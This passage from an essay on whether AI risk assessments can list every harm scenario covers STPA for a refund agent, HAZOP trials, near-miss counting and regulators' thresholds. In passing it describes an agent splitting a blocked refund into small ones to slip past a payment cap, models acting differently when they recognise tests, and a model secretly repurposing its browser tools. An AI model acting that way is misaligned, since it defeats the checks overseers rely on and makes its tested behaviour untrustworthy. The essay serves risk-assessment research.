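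The shop can also restrict the agent to three actions: looking up an order, paying a refund and passing a case to an employee. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool for STPA that mechanically creates four blanks for each action, one for each way an action can be unsafe, such as happening too late or not at all. The refund agent's three actions therefore give twelve blanks, and a language model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply.

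Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction". It is a form of logical completeness that depends on the system description, which the language model writes freely at an earlier step. If that description omits the agent's messages to customers, the tool creates no blanks for them, and nobody asks what happens when the agent promises a refund the shop won't pay. Even with a fixed description, models miss some answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) treats STPA as a closed task in which one document contains everything the analysis needs, and the share of correct answers the models found levelled off at about 92%.

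In a narrow deployment, the shop can also limit the damage from scenarios it hasn't listed. Suppose separate payment software stops the agent from refunding more than $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. If the assessment concerns refund losses above $10 million a year, no sequence of wrong payments can cause such a loss while the cap works, even a sequence nobody thought of. The analyst then needs to list only the ways past the cap, and that list should be much shorter than a list of ways to get a wrong refund. The cap doesn't limit losses from leaked customer data, so those need their own limit.

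### A success scenario for the whole model

The developer of the underlying AI model has a harder job, because the same model also writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions. An S0 for all these uses might be "the model does what its users ask, and nobody suffers serious harm". That covers every possible future, but it is no more help in finding scenarios than "the fill goes well" was for the tank.

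Suppose the developer adds a more specific requirement, "the model answers biology questions accurately". An accurate answer about how a virus spreads is a success if a nurse asked, but the start of a risk scenario if the person asking is making a weapon. The developer could rewrite the requirement as "accurate answers for legitimate purposes", but the user's purpose may not appear anywhere in the conversation. For the refund agent, by contrast, the developer can usually tell from the shop's records whether a refund went well.

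Even if every conversation goes well, the combined result can be bad. In Critch and Russell's "production web", each company gets what it wants from its AI systems, but the companies together cause harm. To rule this out, the developer would have to add requirements about the whole economy, such as how much land and water companies may use. People disagree about what those requirements should be, and a software company has no special authority to set them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a related problem for safety cases, where it is unclear which hazardous events to identify for a frontier AI system and who should decide which types of hazard count.

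The description therefore stops being specific where success begins to depend on people and events outside the deployment. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI coding agent working inside a company that develops frontier AI, a case between the two extremes. They used safety frameworks, laws and other public documents to write down how such a company is supposed to control the agent.

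Some roles in that description had no named holder. The documents mention an authority to pause or restrict the agent without identifying who holds it, and they name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can reduce one. Companies may well have such people and not mention them in public. Still, the exercise supports Kaplan's advice to describe success first, because the gaps appeared before anyone had listed a failure. Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect other analysts to identify different hazards.

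### What makes AI harder than a reactor?

General-purpose AI has open-ended uses, which is probably the most common reason for doubting that anyone can list its risks. This makes scenarios much harder to identify, but it doesn't affect logical completeness, since "serious harm" and "no serious harm" still cover every future. AI lacks a useful set of categories one level below those two. Reactor analysts could argue from physics that a core melts only after a loss of coolant or a transient, whereas no known law limits the ways a model's answers could contribute to a disaster.

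Changing capabilities mainly affect how long a list stays valid. A list for one model may be out of date when the developer releases the next, or when the shop gives its agent a new tool. The workshop participants generally agreed that lists should be updated after such events or a new kind of attack, not only on a fixed schedule. A claim of completeness should therefore specify the model version and tools it covers. Visible changes are manageable, but if a model gains an ability that nobody has tested for, the list can be wrong from the day of release.

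People who adapt are not unique to AI, since reactors also face saboteurs. Often these people change how frequently a scenario occurs without adding a new one to the list. The shop's list may already include "The agent believes a false claim" at once a week, but if a customer posts a trick that works, it could happen a thousand times in a weekend. At other times people invent something new. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models represent one likely attack against an assumed defence, while real attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, so one attack may not represent even a year's risk. Derbyshire (2026), in *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, argues that in open systems such as financial markets, assessors can narrow the gap between what they know and what could happen but never close it, and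 that even a closed gap would soon reopen.

An AI system that finds new paths by itself is a more serious problem. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They say AI systems can discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. Unlike a leaking valve, an AI agent pursuing a goal might find gaps in the analyst's list and use them. If the shop blocks large refunds, an agent trained to please customers could split one into ten small ones. Blocking a listed scenario can therefore make an unlisted one more likely.

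This also weakens defence in depth, since a system that can get past one barrier may be able to get past the next. Tests may not reveal the path either, because, as Lim and Neo note, capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. But a coarse list can still include the outcome, whatever path the system takes to it.

Cox (2020) argues in *Answerable and Unanswerable Questions in Risk Analysis with Open‐World Novelty* that when a complex system can produce truly new events, analysts can't necessarily determine in advance how likely events are, or even which ones are possible. The standard questions of risk analysis then become "undecidable", a mathematical term for questions that no general procedure can always answer. This argument may seem to threaten even logical completeness.

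The best-known undecidable question is whether a computer program will ever stop. No method can answer it for every program, but every program either stops or doesn't, so the headings "stops" and "doesn't stop" are still complete. The same is true of "harm" and "no harm". Undecidability rules out a general method for sorting futures into the two, but particular cases may still be provable. Programmers can prove that many simple programs stop, and the shop may be able to prove that its payment software enforces the cap.

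Cox is also fairly hopeful, because AI methods already help robots and automatic controllers learn and act effectively despite such uncertainty. This should reassure an operator who can correct a system's mistakes more than a regulator who has to decide in advance whether to approve a system that could make a mistake nobody can correct.

### Can AI find the missing scenarios?

If AI systems can find new paths to harm, analysts can use them to look for those paths first. The tests published in 2026 suggest that language models produce many scenarios but are unreliable. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), four models wrote HAZOP worksheets, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. Gemini produced the most, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, 6 to 13 of Gemini's scenarios would make sense, and they might still include one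 that the engineers had missed.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with professional engineers on hazard analyses from the car industry. In every case the car produced unintended drive force, and the models had to work out what could happen in a given driving situation. They almost always named everyone at risk, but often left out the details that made the situation dangerous. They were worse at judging how serious the hazards were. When asked to reason step by step, they dismissed 41% of the cases that engineers thought needed special safety requirements, compared with 15% without that instruction. An analyst who let these models filter a scenario list would lose many real hazards. The test also supplied the fault, so it can't show whether a model would discover one that nobody had considered.

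Novelty is harder to test. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes 8,356 AI-generated risk scenarios for AI agents at work. Workers rated a sample of them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility on average, and a language model judge rated the full set 4.81. The model's ratings agreed least with the workers' on novelty, so its novelty ratings are weak evidence that the set contains anything new.

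Derbyshire suggests a more deliberate way to find new scenarios by combining facts that people already know. Before September 2001, American agencies knew about hijackings and suicide attacks, and the FBI knew that terrorists were training at flight schools. Combining these facts could have suggested that someone might use an airliner as a missile. Derbyshire admits that this is far easier to see afterwards, because the method would also have produced many other plausible combinations. A language model can generate thousands of combinations, but someone still has to decide which ones to take seriously, and the car-industry results suggest that the model shouldn't make that decision alone.

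The order of work may matter as much as the quality of the model. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking it and look less for what it omits. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 60% of the hazards, and an AI system finds 50%. If they work separately and their findings are independent, together they find 80%. If the engineer reads the draft first and then finds only 20% of what it missed, the total is 60%, the same as the engineer would have found alone.

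This is a theory based on earlier research into automation, and the loss in any real team is unknown. Calculating the percentages also requires a complete list of hazards, and, as Siddique says, nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found everything. But working separately takes little extra effort, and the overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed.

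Another way to measure a search is to plant a known number of items and count how many it finds. Ordinary searches lack this known total. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes testing the people who approve AI systems by planting two or three errors in a plausible analysis. They would also spend 90 minutes, without automated help, using guide words to look for unrecorded objections. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI investigators in a similar way, using 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. The usefulness of the investigators' tools varied dramatically with how the models had been trained, so a good score on planted behaviours may not predict how well investigators find behaviours that arise by accident.

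### Looking for surprises in real use

Some scenarios may appear only when many people use a system. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' reactions for signs that a model did something wrong. This method can reveal problems that nobody listed, but only after they have happened and only if users notice them.

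A related method is to look for surprises before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the method also revealed that GPT-5.1 was secretly using its browser tools as a calculator, which was a new behaviour.

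This is good evidence about common behaviour, because the conversations come from actual users and nobody has to name the problem in advance. It is much weaker for rare events. AlgeriaTech reports that the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a service handled 100 million messages a day, something just below that limit could happen almost 500 times a day undetected. Old conversations also can't include uses that people will invent only once they have the new model.

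### How much can the unlisted scenarios add?

Suppose a regulator accepts at most 0.001 catastrophes per year from an AI system, and the modelled scenarios add up to 0.0002. The system meets the limit only if the missing scenarios add no more than 0.0008, which is four times the modelled total. A decision to approve the system could therefore be correct even if the model covered only a fifth of the total risk.

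If Murray and colleagues are right that entirely new scenarios add little over a year, those alone would not use up the allowance. But the allowance also has to cover errors in the modelled total and scenarios that analysts know about and didn't model, which in their cyber work means most of the grid. If the listed scenarios actually add up to 0.0006, the missing ones can add only 0.0004.

The absence of catastrophes so far can't show that a set of scenarios is complete. Under the constant-rate formula, an analyst would need about 3,700 years without an unlisted catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate of such catastrophes is below 0.0008 per year. A thousand companies using the same AI model for four years would not provide 4,000 independent years of evidence, because one flaw in the model could affect all of them at once.

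Experience from other industries doesn't settle it either. NASA uses a ratio of about 4 as its margin for projects like the Space Shuttle. A ratio of 4 would put the total at exactly 0.001. NASA's highest ratio, 9, would put the total at 0.002, and the system would not pass. There is no good reason to expect either ratio to hold for AI.

Near misses are more promising. A developer could fix its scenario list on 1 January and then record every near miss for a year, noting which ones the list had not included. Suppose 30 out of 100 were missing, the same share that the NRC's models missed among American reactor precursors. If listed and unlisted near misses were equally likely to turn into catastrophes, the unlisted scenarios would add

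0.0002 × 30/70 ≈ 0.00009 per year

and the system would pass easily. If each unlisted near miss were ten times as dangerous, they would add about 0.00086, and it would fail. The count would therefore have to come with a judgement of how close each event came to disaster, on which two groups of reactor experts once differed by a factor of more than 100.

AI developers don't yet have good records. Jackson and colleagues say near misses that might stand in for catastrophes are poorly documented. Some workshop participants wanted an independent body to collect reports, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. For loss of control, even the modelled total would be hard to defend, since Carlucci and colleagues find no established way to break such scenarios into quantifiable steps.

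If a regulator's limit is 0.001 per year, it could reject a system whose listed scenarios alone were soundly estimated to total 0.002, even if the list was incomplete. To approve a system whose listed scenarios total 0.0002, the regulator needs evidence that unlisted scenarios add no more than 0.0008, and nobody has yet shown how to get that evidence for a general-purpose model.
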